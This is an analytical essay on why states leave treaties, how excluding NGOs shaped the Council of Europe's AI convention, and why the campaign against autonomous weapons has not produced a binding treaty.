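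Governments that have left the International Criminal Court have mostly done so because it threatened to investigate them. Burundi left in October 2017, after the prosecutor began examining political violence there. The Philippines left in March 2019, after the prosecutor turned to killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs. Hungary gave a year's notice in June 2025 for a different reason. It had just hosted the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, despite the court's warrant for his arrest. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September 2025 that they would leave too.

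The International Criminal Court's treaty limits what a government gains by leaving, because the court keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed while the state was a member. Philippine police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte on the court's warrant in March 2025, six years after the country left.

South Africa and the Gambia both gave notice in 2016 that they would leave the International Criminal Court, but revoked it in early 2017, before it took effect. The Gambia did so under a new president. In South Africa, a court had ruled that the government needed parliament's approval before giving notice. An opposition party brought that case, and a constitutional advocacy group joined it.

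### Treaties between great powers

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001 because it wanted to build defences that the treaty forbade, mainly against countries like North Korea. In 2019 it left the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, after accusing Russia for years of developing a banned missile. American officials also disliked that the treaty did not limit China.

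The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted some flights, and Russia followed in December 2021. More than 30 other countries are still parties. New START capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

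The table also includes the 1963 test ban, which three governments finished in ten days of closed talks.

| Treaty | In force from | First exit, or end | Years until then | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | 1999 | December 2025 | 27 | In force, 162 parties |
| International Criminal Court | 2002 | October 2017 | 15 | In force |
| Cluster munitions | 2010 | March 2025 | 15 | In force |
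| Partial test ban | 1963 | None | 63 so far | In force |
| Anti-ballistic missiles | 1972 | June 2002 | 30 | Ended |
| 1987 missile treaty | 1988 | August 2019 | 31 | Ended |
| Open Skies | 2002 | November 2020 | 19 | In force without the US and Russia |
| New START | 2011 | February 2026 | 15 | Ended |

The closed treaties look slightly better on time to the first exit, while the campaigners' treaties look much better on whether the treaty still exists. Both differences mostly reflect the number of parties. Suppose every party has a 1 per cent chance of leaving its treaty in any given year. A treaty between two states would last about 50 years on average, because either exit would end it. A treaty with 160 parties would lose at least one in about four years out of five, since 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰ is about 0.8, but after 50 years it would still have about 97 members.

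Eight treaties are also too few to estimate a rate for either group. The five exits from the landmine treaty are closer to one event than five, because neighbouring governments reacted to the same war and three of them gave notice on the same day. New START had an end date from the beginning. The closed treaties in the table are well known partly because they ended dramatically, while the test ban has survived with little attention.

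The reasons governments left these treaties are easier to compare than how long the treaties lasted. In both groups, governments usually left because they had come to want something the treaty forbade, or because they thought a rival was gaining by breaking it or staying outside it. Campaigners' involvement in the drafting did not protect a treaty from either problem.

### Does stigma restrain the United States?

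Campaigners often claim that a ban also restrains states that never join, because it makes the weapon shameful. UN votes give this some support. In December 2024, 173 states voted for the yearly resolution on the landmine treaty, more than had joined it. Russia voted against and 14 states abstained. But such a vote commits a government to very little, so conduct is better evidence. The United States is a useful case because its landmine policy has changed so often.

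In June 2014, at the treaty's review conference in Mozambique, the Obama administration announced that it would stop producing or acquiring anti-personnel mines. That September it ruled out using them anywhere except the Korean peninsula. It also said it would work towards joining the treaty. The Stimson Center's *The US Just Gave Greater Legitimacy to Landmines* describes how the Trump administration cancelled these limits in 2020, allowing commanders to use "non-persistent" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, anywhere in the world. In June 2022 President Biden again limited the use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula and promised not to export them, but in late 2024 he sent some to Ukraine under what officials called a limited exception.

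On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reversed the land mine policy again. The Department of War memo requires a new policy with no geographic limits and gives regional commanders authority to use mines. Hegseth called mines a "force multiplier", according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, and asked for recommendations within 90 days.

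American conduct changed less than American policy, at least until 2024. Abramson finds that the United States has used treaty-banned mines only once since the treaty, in an isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002. There was no known use even between 2020 and 2022, when American policy widely allowed it. The United States also made no new mines of this kind and became the largest funder of mine clearance.

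This record fits the stigma argument, but it also fits the simpler explanation that American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had little use for minefields because they moved around a lot and mostly fought insurgents. The transfers to Ukraine are a better test, because the mines had an obvious use there in slowing Russian infantry. The administration was sympathetic to the ban and had promised not to help anyone break it, but it still sent mines to a country that was a party to the treaty.

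The latest evidence comes from the war with Iran. In March 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported images of what appeared to be American anti-tank mines there, from a system called Gator. Gator's last known use in combat was in 1991, according to The War Zone's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers* (2026). The treaty does not ban anti-tank mines, so the images don't establish that the United States has gone back to using anti-personnel mines, which the treaty does ban. But Gator also includes an anti-personnel mine. In its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), sent on 6 April, Human Rights Watch asked whether American forces had used anti-personnel mines as well, and what the current policy was.

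Stigma probably had some effect. Otherwise it is hard to explain why Obama made the announcement at the treaty's own conference, or why Biden's officials presented the transfers as an exception. But stigma seems to have made mines politically harder to use without making their use unthinkable. The United States is also legally bound by the weaker CCW protocol, and the Department of Defense said in its 2020 policy that it would continue to respect it. That protocol bans air-dropped anti-personnel mines that do not self-destruct, so some American restraint comes from the text that campaigners found inadequate.

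### Defenders at home or low costs?

Participation could make a treaty last by giving it defenders in each country. An NGO that helped write a treaty often has staff who understand it and contacts in the ministries, and it has a reason to fight a withdrawal. The South African court case shows how outside groups can delay an exit, although the opposition party led the effort.

In 2025 the landmine treaty's defenders had very little influence on the parliaments of Lithuania and Finland. Despite a petition and appeals from Nobel laureates, Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the treaty by 107 votes to none, with three abstentions, and Finland's by 157 to 18.

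The alternative explanation is that treaties last as long as their members give up little by staying in. Most parties to the landmine treaty do not expect an invasion and would not lay mines even if the treaty allowed it. This explanation fits the withdrawals, which came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and only from states that border Russia. It also fits the American exit from the missile defence treaty and the departures from the International Criminal Court.

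A withdrawal alone does not show that the treaty had become a burden. The earlier advice from the armed forces is independent evidence, and it suggests that the military burden of staying in was small. The political burden may have been greater, because a government that kept the ban could look careless about defence. Leaving also had few consequences, since the other parties did little more than express regret. The burden of staying in therefore still explains the withdrawals better than a lack of defenders does, but only if it includes how the treaty looks to frightened voters.

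Norway best supports the idea that domestic defenders matter. It belonged to the core group and hosted the final conference, and Norwegian People's Aid is one of the best-known NGOs in mine clearance. Norway also borders Russia, but it has stayed in the treaty and was one of the 22 parties that expressed concern about the withdrawals. However, its border is only about 200 kilometres long, compared with more than 1,300 for Finland, so the ban may simply be less of a burden for Norway.

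None of the five states that left had been in the core group, and Finland and Poland joined only in 2012. The withdrawals are therefore strong evidence that membership alone does not give a treaty effective defenders. They are weaker evidence about countries whose own NGOs helped produce the treaty, because hardly any of those countries except Norway have faced a comparable threat.

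## How did access affect the AI agreements reached so far?

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the best test so far, because governments let NGOs into the preparatory work and then kept them out of the drafting. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The convention's final provisions on companies, national security and bans were weaker than those in the early drafts. Excluding NGOs probably explains only part of this, since one of the largest cuts came before the exclusion and several governments had their own reasons to want a weaker text.

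### From observers to outsiders

From 2019 to 2021 a preparatory committee worked out what a treaty might contain. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) reports that civil society observers took part in all of its meetings for two years and contributed suggestions. One of the article's three writers, Marc Rotenberg, founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), one of the observers. In AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)*, from December 2021, four organisations also praised their access but regretted that many member states clearly intended to narrow the scope of any treaty. So some governments already wanted a weaker text while NGOs were still taking part in the meetings.

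A new committee began negotiating in April 2022. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, each member state had one vote, while the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and a number of NGOs, academic bodies and internet companies could take part without voting. The chair circulated a zero draft that June, and governments, companies and NGOs sent comments on it.

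In January 2023 the drafting moved to a group of states and the EU. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the United States had asked for this so that countries' positions would not become public. Euractiv's anonymous sources said that the committee never formally decided on the American proposal, but that the secretariat recorded it in the minutes as if it had. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) points out that the group also shut out other Council of Europe participants. The bodies entitled to attend the full committee included the Parliamentary Assembly and the Commissioner for Human Rights.

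These talks were less closed than the ones in Moscow in 1963, because the committee published drafts in February, July and December 2023. Global Partners Digital (2023), one of the observers, published a detailed analysis of the first draft. But observers could no longer argue about wording in the sessions or find out which government had proposed it. Companies lost their seats too, though they could still lobby governments individually. Müller, in *Battle in Strasbourg*, names company lobbying as one of the pressures NGOs were trying to counter.

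### Complaints and replies

Eleven organisations protested against the exclusion in July 2023. Their statement, Digitale Gesellschaft's *Negotiations of Council of Europe [Framework] Convention on AI* (2023), argues that it broke the committee's terms of reference, which call for strengthening the "meaningful participation of civil society". The statement omits the clause's opening words, "where relevant", which a government could cite to argue that it had some discretion.

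The United States reportedly gave the usual reason for closed talks, that governments can make trial offers more easily in private. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, the Council of Europe was also partly following the way it had drafted its 2001 convention on cybercrime, although it had welcomed NGOs when it later updated its convention on data protection.

Official accounts mostly do not accept that the process was closed. In its explanatory report on the convention, the Council of Europe (2024) counts 68 civil society and industry representatives who took part as observers alongside states. Its secretary general, Marija Pejčinović Burić, called the drafting "open and inclusive" when the first states signed, as Irish Tech News reported. Both descriptions fit the full committee much better than the drafting group, so they do little to answer the complaint.

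### Four clauses, five texts

The table follows the four most important disputes from the preparatory report to the final text.

| Subject | Preparatory report, December 2021 | Zero draft, June 2022 | Revised draft, January 2023 | Draft of December 2023 | Final text, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Same scope as governments | Same scope as governments | In scope, with looser duties in places | Three competing options | Each state chooses how to deal with them |
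| National security | Left open | No exemption | No exemption | Four competing exemptions | Exempt |
| Bans | States should be able to impose them | A list of banned practices, and a power to ban others | A power to impose bans | Mechanisms for bans, in brackets | A duty to assess the need for bans |
| Oversight | Independent national authorities suggested | Required | Required | Required | Required, plus reports to the other parties |

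The Council of Europe's preparatory report, *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), recommended that the treaty apply equally to public bodies and companies. Article 4 of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) followed this recommendation. Statewatch mistakenly describes that draft as covering only the public sector.

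The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) kept companies in scope but set weaker requirements for them. For private services such as banking or housing, it mostly called for states to make sure AI complied with the laws that already applied to companies.

The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December shows that governments still disagreed about how the treaty should apply to companies. One option covered public authorities and companies equally. Another covered public authorities and required states only to take "appropriate steps" on companies. A third nominally covered both but let states deal with companies gradually.

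The final text, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, is closest to the second option. Public authorities, and companies acting on their behalf, must follow the convention. For all other companies, each state must "address risks and impacts" and declare how it will do so. It can apply the convention's main chapters to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", which, according to the explanatory report, can be voluntary and do not have to include new laws. Each state can change its declaration at any time.

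Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to companies, so they would cover a private bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan. Ukraine has chosen to take other appropriate measures instead, so a bank doing the same there could be subject only to a voluntary code.

The treatment of national security changed in a similar way. The preparatory report excluded only national defence, which the Council of Europe's founding statute puts outside its work, and left national security for later. The first two drafts also excluded only defence, although the zero draft allowed some limits on individual rights for security reasons. By December 2023 there were four versions of a security exemption, three of which covered only "essential" security interests and applied only if the activity complied with international law. The final exemption drops the word "essential" and replaces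 the condition with an "understanding" that states will comply with international law and respect their democratic institutions.

The exemption still has limits. According to the explanatory report, the convention covers ordinary policing as long as national security is not at stake, and it covers systems with both security and civilian uses when a state uses them for civilian purposes. However, the report is not a binding interpretation of the treaty.

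The clause on bans changed the most. The preparatory report proposed letting states suspend or ban AI uses that posed an unacceptable risk. The zero draft went further and banned some practices outright. Public authorities could not use biometrics to identify people or infer their emotions, and nobody could use certain kinds of social scoring to decide who gets essential services. The chair had removed this list by 6 January 2023. The closed group was due to start from that revised draft, so the group cannot have removed the list.

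In July 2023 the chair proposed a stronger clause on bans. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) would have required states to set up mechanisms for banning uses incompatible with human rights. But an asterisk marks this clause as one the committee had not yet discussed, so it shows what the chair wanted and not what governments had accepted in private. The final text only requires each state to "assess the need" for a ban, even for uses the state itself considers incompatible with human rights.

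The oversight provisions fared better in the negotiations. The zero draft required independent national authorities, mainly to supervise the rules on risk assessment. The Council of Europe's December draft required independent mechanisms, with enough powers and resources, to oversee compliance with the whole convention, and the final Article 26 keeps this requirement. During the closed phase, governments also added a reporting duty that was in none of the earlier drafts. Each party must report to the others within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the convention to public authorities and how it deals with companies.

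Another change affected almost every clause. The zero draft required states to take the necessary measures in their domestic legislation. From December 2023, the text instead required them to "adopt or maintain" measures, which can be administrative. As the explanatory report confirms, a state can comply by keeping rules it already had, so the convention requires very little change from such a state.

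### What the NGOs got

The July 2023 statement contained eight demands, and the final text meets few of them. The signatories wanted equal coverage of public and private bodies and no exemption for defence or national security, and they got neither. They wanted the convention to express rights as rights, but many of its provisions are general principles that each state applies in a way that suits its own legal system. They also asked for a public register of AI systems used by governments or posing high risks. The final text contains no register and drops a clause from the 2023 drafts on publishing, where appropriate, information about risks.

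The signatories made fairly modest requests on bans, but got less than they asked for. They wanted clear criteria, and for each state to provide for bans where it considered them "appropriate and necessary", wording already in the revised draft. They did not ask for the zero draft's list of banned practices.

The NGOs did better on remedies and oversight. The convention requires that people affected by an AI system have an effective way to complain to the authorities, a provision that first appeared, in brackets, in December 2023. It also requires national oversight bodies to be independent, as the NGOs had asked. The NGOs had also wanted an independent enforcement body at the Council of Europe, but the convention instead has a conference of governments, which can make recommendations and hold public hearings "where appropriate".

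About 50 organisations tried again before the last session in March 2024, using ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* to ask governments to cover companies equally and reject blanket exemptions for national security. The final text includes a procedure that was not among the December options, under which each government publicly declares its choice on companies. This may be a response to the criticism, but it could equally be a compromise between governments that disagreed about scope.

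The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), made up of elected politicians, shared the NGOs' main complaint. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Assembly welcomed the finished draft but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally. PACE had always held that companies should be in scope, and it asked member states to apply the convention fully to them when ratifying it. Governments still adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 without changing the two-track approach.

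### Was it the closed door or the United States?

The other main explanation is that the United States and other non-members weakened the text, and would have done so even if NGOs had been present. Eleven non-European states, including Australia, Israel and Japan, took part in the negotiations. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova also attributes the way the treaty treats public authorities and companies to the context in which states negotiated it.

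The timing does not fit this explanation perfectly. The United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico had already been involved in the preparatory committee, according to *The Council of Europe's recommendation for a legal framework on AI*, and that committee recommended full coverage of companies. But its report was not binding, so a government that disliked a recommendation could wait and oppose it in the negotiation itself.

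The United States also had no vote. The member states could have adopted a stricter text without it, but they wanted its signature. Euractiv's sources said the secretariat was willing to close the talks for the same reason. The majority in Rome likewise weakened its text in 1998 to win over France.

Some Europeans wanted a narrower treaty too. In its comments on the zero draft, the United Kingdom did not join the delegations that asked for the treaty to cover companies, and it warned against burdening companies. The European Commission wanted to finish the EU's AI Act first, and in August 2022 it told member governments to hold back from the negotiations. The AI Act also exempts national security, so EU governments probably would have wanted such an exemption in the convention even if the Americans had not taken part.

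If excluding NGOs was the main cause of the weaker text, most of what they cared about should have weakened after January 2023, when the exclusion began. If governments' own interests were the main cause, the clauses that limited powerful governments and companies should have weakened whether or not NGOs were present. The evidence fits the second explanation better. The list of bans disappeared before NGOs were excluded. After they were excluded, national oversight survived and governments added a duty to report. The clauses that weakened most after January 2023 were those on companies and national security, where the United States and at least some European governments had reasons to want freedom of action.

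This evidence is not conclusive, because the sessions were closed to hide governments' positions. If the United States asked for the closure, then the closure and American influence are also not separate causes. Closing the sessions may have mattered mostly because it protected European governments that agreed with Washington. The December draft listed the options on companies without saying which governments supported them. If an NGO had known which options its own government supported, it could have put pressure on that government at home, as Mines Action Canada did in 1997 when it accused the Canadian government of selling out. That might have moved a few European governments towards equal coverage of companies. It would have had much less effect on the United States, which could have declined to sign.

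### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The weaker text did attract signatures, with 21 signatories listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in October 2026. They include five of the eleven non-European negotiators: the United States, which signed on the first day, and Canada, Israel, Japan and Uruguay.

Only the European Union has ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (eucrim). The EU is not a member state, so all three are still missing. Because there is also a waiting period of about three months, the convention could not take effect before April 2027 even if enough states ratified it in December 2026.

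The EU, the only party to ratify the convention so far, declared that it would apply the convention's principles to companies by implementing the AI Act. It therefore plans to meet this obligation mainly through a law it passed in 2024. Norway and Ukraine have signed but not ratified, so their declarations on companies have no effect yet.

The concessions on companies and security have not yet led to broad participation. The United States has signed but not ratified. No state is bound by the text yet, so it is too early to judge whether having NGOs in the drafting group would have made it last longer.

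### Open talks without a treaty text

The United Nations has opened its AI discussions much more widely, but there was no treaty text to negotiate. In 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write reports that inform governments without prescribing policy. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can impose obligations on states or companies.

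The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, including academics and representatives of companies and NGOs (EJIL: Talk!, *Dialogue as Governance*, 2026). Civil society could also speak in the part of the meeting meant for senior government officials. Raman Jit Singh Chima gave a keynote there for APC, an international network of digital rights organisations, and argued that the development of AI was not inevitable and that governments should learn from earlier work on governing the internet (APC, 2026).

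This was better access than NGOs had in the Council of Europe's drafting group, but there was much less for them to influence. The main written result was a non-binding 18-page summary, which the two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released on 8 September. Member states lead the process, which meets next in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the next chairs should then work towards "common understandings" on priority areas. Those could give civil society something more definite to influence, though they would still fall well short of a treaty.

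The governments' statements in Geneva also suggest that a binding UN text would have been hard to agree on. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules based on human rights law. The statement by the G77 and China did not mention human rights, nor did those of Japan and Türkiye. EJIL: Talk! found more agreement on giving all countries access to AI technology, but very little on where states should deal with the risks that AI development poses to peace and security. The presence of NGOs did not cause these disagreements, and there is no sign that it reduced them.

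China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding treaty in July 2026. That total is hard to compare with the smaller number of signatories the Council of Europe's convention had gained in two years, because a treaty that founds an organisation can deal mostly with membership, funding and decision-making. A state may therefore be able to sign it without promising to regulate any AI system. The number of signatures also does not show whether anyone outside the governments saw a draft, so it is not evidence for or against participation.

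### What civil society is asking for now

Some of the NGOs that want more access do not want a comprehensive AI treaty. On 2 October 2026, MAP-AI (2026), a project of an Indian university centre and the Global Network Initiative, published an open letter with 80 endorsements from organisations and individual experts. The project is not purely a civil society one, because the Global Network Initiative's members include technology companies. The letter warns governments not to use urgency as a reason to exclude people. It also calls for the deep involvement of outsiders who do not work for companies, because they could provide independent expertise and guard against industry capture and government abuse.

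But the letter calls for several overlapping initiatives rather than one treaty with a global regulator. It proposes that the UN panel and the Dialogue build agreement on a basic set of issues grounded in human rights law, and that the AI summits hold governments and companies to their promises. If governments negotiated a treaty like PauseAI's, with an international safety agency, some of the organisations admitted to the talks would probably argue against the agency.

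## Why has the campaign on autonomous weapons not produced a treaty?

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs, has campaigned since 2013 for a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. On 21 November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) instead agreed to spend two more years on a text that may never be binding. Most of them wanted a binding treaty, but Russia and the United States did not, and under the consensus rule either could block one. This explains the result in the CCW, but not why the willing states have stayed there, when supporters of a landmine ban left within months of its disappointing 1996 text.

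### How NGOs chose the issue

Autonomous weapons identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, according to UN guidance that Jurist cites. An armed drone would be autonomous in this sense if it searched an area and attacked any vehicle that matched a stored profile, but not if a pilot picked the target on a screen.

In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter examines why NGOs campaign on some problems and ignore others that seem just as serious. Carpenter argues that a few well-connected organisations, such as Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, act as gatekeepers. Smaller groups bring them ideas, which rarely get far unless a gatekeeper adopts them. The gatekeepers consider an issue's merits, but also whether it suits their mandate, who is proposing it, and what their partners are already working on.

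Autonomous weapons are one of Carpenter's cases. A group of academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 and called for limits on such weapons, but the large NGOs did not take up the cause at first because the weapons had no victims yet and sounded like science fiction. Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban in November 2012, and the campaign's coalition launched in London in April 2013. Its early members included Mines Action Canada and the Nobel Women's Initiative, chaired by Jody Williams, who had coordinated the landmine campaign.

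So the campaign had experience. The gatekeepers also brought a familiar model, a treaty against one class of weapon, which may suit autonomous weapons less well than it suited landmines.

### What the campaign changed

NGOs got the subject onto the agenda quickly. In November 2013, seven months after the campaign's launch, the CCW's parties agreed to hold a meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three of these meetings from 2014 to 2016, after which the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The NGOs had help from Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator who called for a moratorium in May 2013, and from the French ambassador who chaired the CCW that year and proposed the mandate.

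The campaign also influenced the vocabulary. Article 36, a British NGO in the coalition, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and the ICRC still uses it. By September 2025 the GGE was debating "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025), a report by Reaching Critical Will, an NGO that monitors the talks. But a Pentagon directive of November 2012, written before the coalition launched, required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The GGE's phrase seems to combine Article 36's wording with the Pentagon's.

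The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put the phrase into a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as the talks went on. A working paper submitted to the CCW (2025) thanks the ICRC and NGOs for their "expert insights" on it. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes an online meeting in January 2026 at which the chair took observers, including civil society groups, through his latest changes. NGOs therefore had real access to the drafting. But neither source links a particular clause to an NGO, and the thanks may be only a diplomatic courtesy.

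Even the rolling text was provisional. *Rolling text* (2025), from the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), states that nothing has reached consensus until everything has. The United States and Russia later removed provisions on ethics and oversight, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair says in a UN transcript (2026). Human Rights Watch complains in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understates the group's progress, but accepts it as a sufficient basis for negotiations.

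Support among governments has grown, although some of the numbers make it look larger than it is. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the rolling text (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to start negotiating "an instrument". An instrument need not be binding, so a government could vote for this resolution without wanting a treaty. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The United States had voted for the first General Assembly resolution on these weapons in 2023, under a different president.

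The Stop Killer Robots coalition published its own count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, midway through the November conference. Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument, which is a weaker claim. Reuters gave a similar figure of about 100 in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). If all 98 are among the CCW's 128 parties, they would have had 12 votes more than a two-thirds majority requires.

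### A week in Geneva

The most detailed account of the November conference comes from Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter about the talks and works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty. News agencies confirm the main events, but Løvold is the only source for several of the intermediate steps.

On 23 October, before governments met, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, circulated a fairly ambitious proposed mandate for 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) compares it with an earlier proposal by seven countries for 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027.

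Russia began by disputing who could speak. On 12 and 13 November it had stalled two smaller CCW meetings, which ended without adopting their agendas. According to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026), Russia wanted observers to speak only in one slot at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". If any party complained that an observer had broken this condition, the whole slot would end. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The restriction would have covered NGOs, but the main target was the European Union, which had often used its observer status to condemn the invasion of Ukraine.

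On Monday 16 November, Russia also blocked the main conference's agenda, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports. By Tuesday, delegates were nevertheless giving speeches about the mandate. They then drafted it in a closed-door meeting, with the current wording displayed on a screen. The table follows that wording and draws mostly on Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

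| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
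| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

The purpose of the text also became weaker. By Thursday evening, one sentence said it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary". Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is already a framework with protocols attached. Delegates told one another that the Russian head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations, which may have been true or just a bargaining tactic.

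The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding.

The group's mandate has progressed slightly since 2021, when the parties told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in GGE on LAWS, 2022). The 2023 mandate asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" and left the instrument's nature open (repeated in CCW, 2025). The group may now write the instrument itself, but its nature is still open after five years, and any party can still prevent it from becoming binding.

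Keeping observers out of the drafting probably made little difference. The United States and Russia had publicly opposed binding rules for months, so the closed meeting did not hide their position, and Løvold published each new wording the same day. The closed meeting also seems to have kept out some governments. On the final day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair about the exclusion of states that are not CCW parties, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a website's summary of a Guardian report.

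NGOs had less influence on their allies than one might expect. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had said that states should reject any mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources". Treaty supporters also had vetoes, so any of them could have followed this advice. Supporters of the cluster munitions ban had blocked a weak CCW text for similar reasons in 2011, but this time treaty supporters accepted the compromise. Brazil belonged to the group of seven, but its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said before the conference ended that delegates could not leave "with empty hands".

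### Who wanted what

Neither the United States nor Russia would accept an obligation to negotiate a binding text, and Israel also opposed binding rules. The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed taking five years to settle a mandate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch dismissed that proposal, arguing that states can negotiate a whole treaty within 15 months. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians were filibustering, while the Americans were at least looking for wording that everyone could accept.

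According to the same Guardian report, China and Iran said they supported or would accept a new protocol. China's position may commit it to less than it seems. In a 2018 working paper, it listed the features of the weapons it considered unacceptable, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they can extend their own capabilities by learning. If a ban covered only weapons with all of these features, it would apply to very few real weapons.

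Reports of the European position conflict. Bot Mutiny's summary lists European and NATO states, including Ukraine, among those willing to accept a protocol, but it also lists the United Kingdom, France and Germany, along with Japan, South Korea and Turkey, as advocates of a non-binding agreement. Both could be true if these governments preferred a non-binding text but would not have blocked a protocol. Europe was divided in any case, because Austria, Belgium and Ireland led the push for a treaty, alongside Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

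### Why mines were easier

Governments that gave up landmines mostly thought they could manage without them, but the military value of autonomous weapons seems to be rising. Reuters reports that forces have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. A drone that can finish an attack alone keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, and one operator can launch many. A government that gives up such weapons also has to consider what its rivals will do. Five governments bordering Russia have recently left even the landmine treaty.

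The CCW's history suggests that a weapon's military value matters more than the veto alone. In October 1995 its parties agreed by consensus to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC had campaigned for the ban. The major powers could accept it because they had little need for such weapons. At the same meeting in Vienna, the parties failed to agree on mines, which several of those powers wanted to keep.

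Landmine survivors could come to a conference and say what had injured them. A survivor of a drone strike usually can't know whether a person or a program chose the target, and the wreckage may look the same either way. Activists believe that drones have attacked without human control only in isolated cases so far, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). The campaign is therefore mostly asking governments to prevent a future harm. The public seems to agree with it. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute, an NGO that also campaigns on the issue, 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty. But agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, so the result is weak evidence that anyone would change their vote over the issue.

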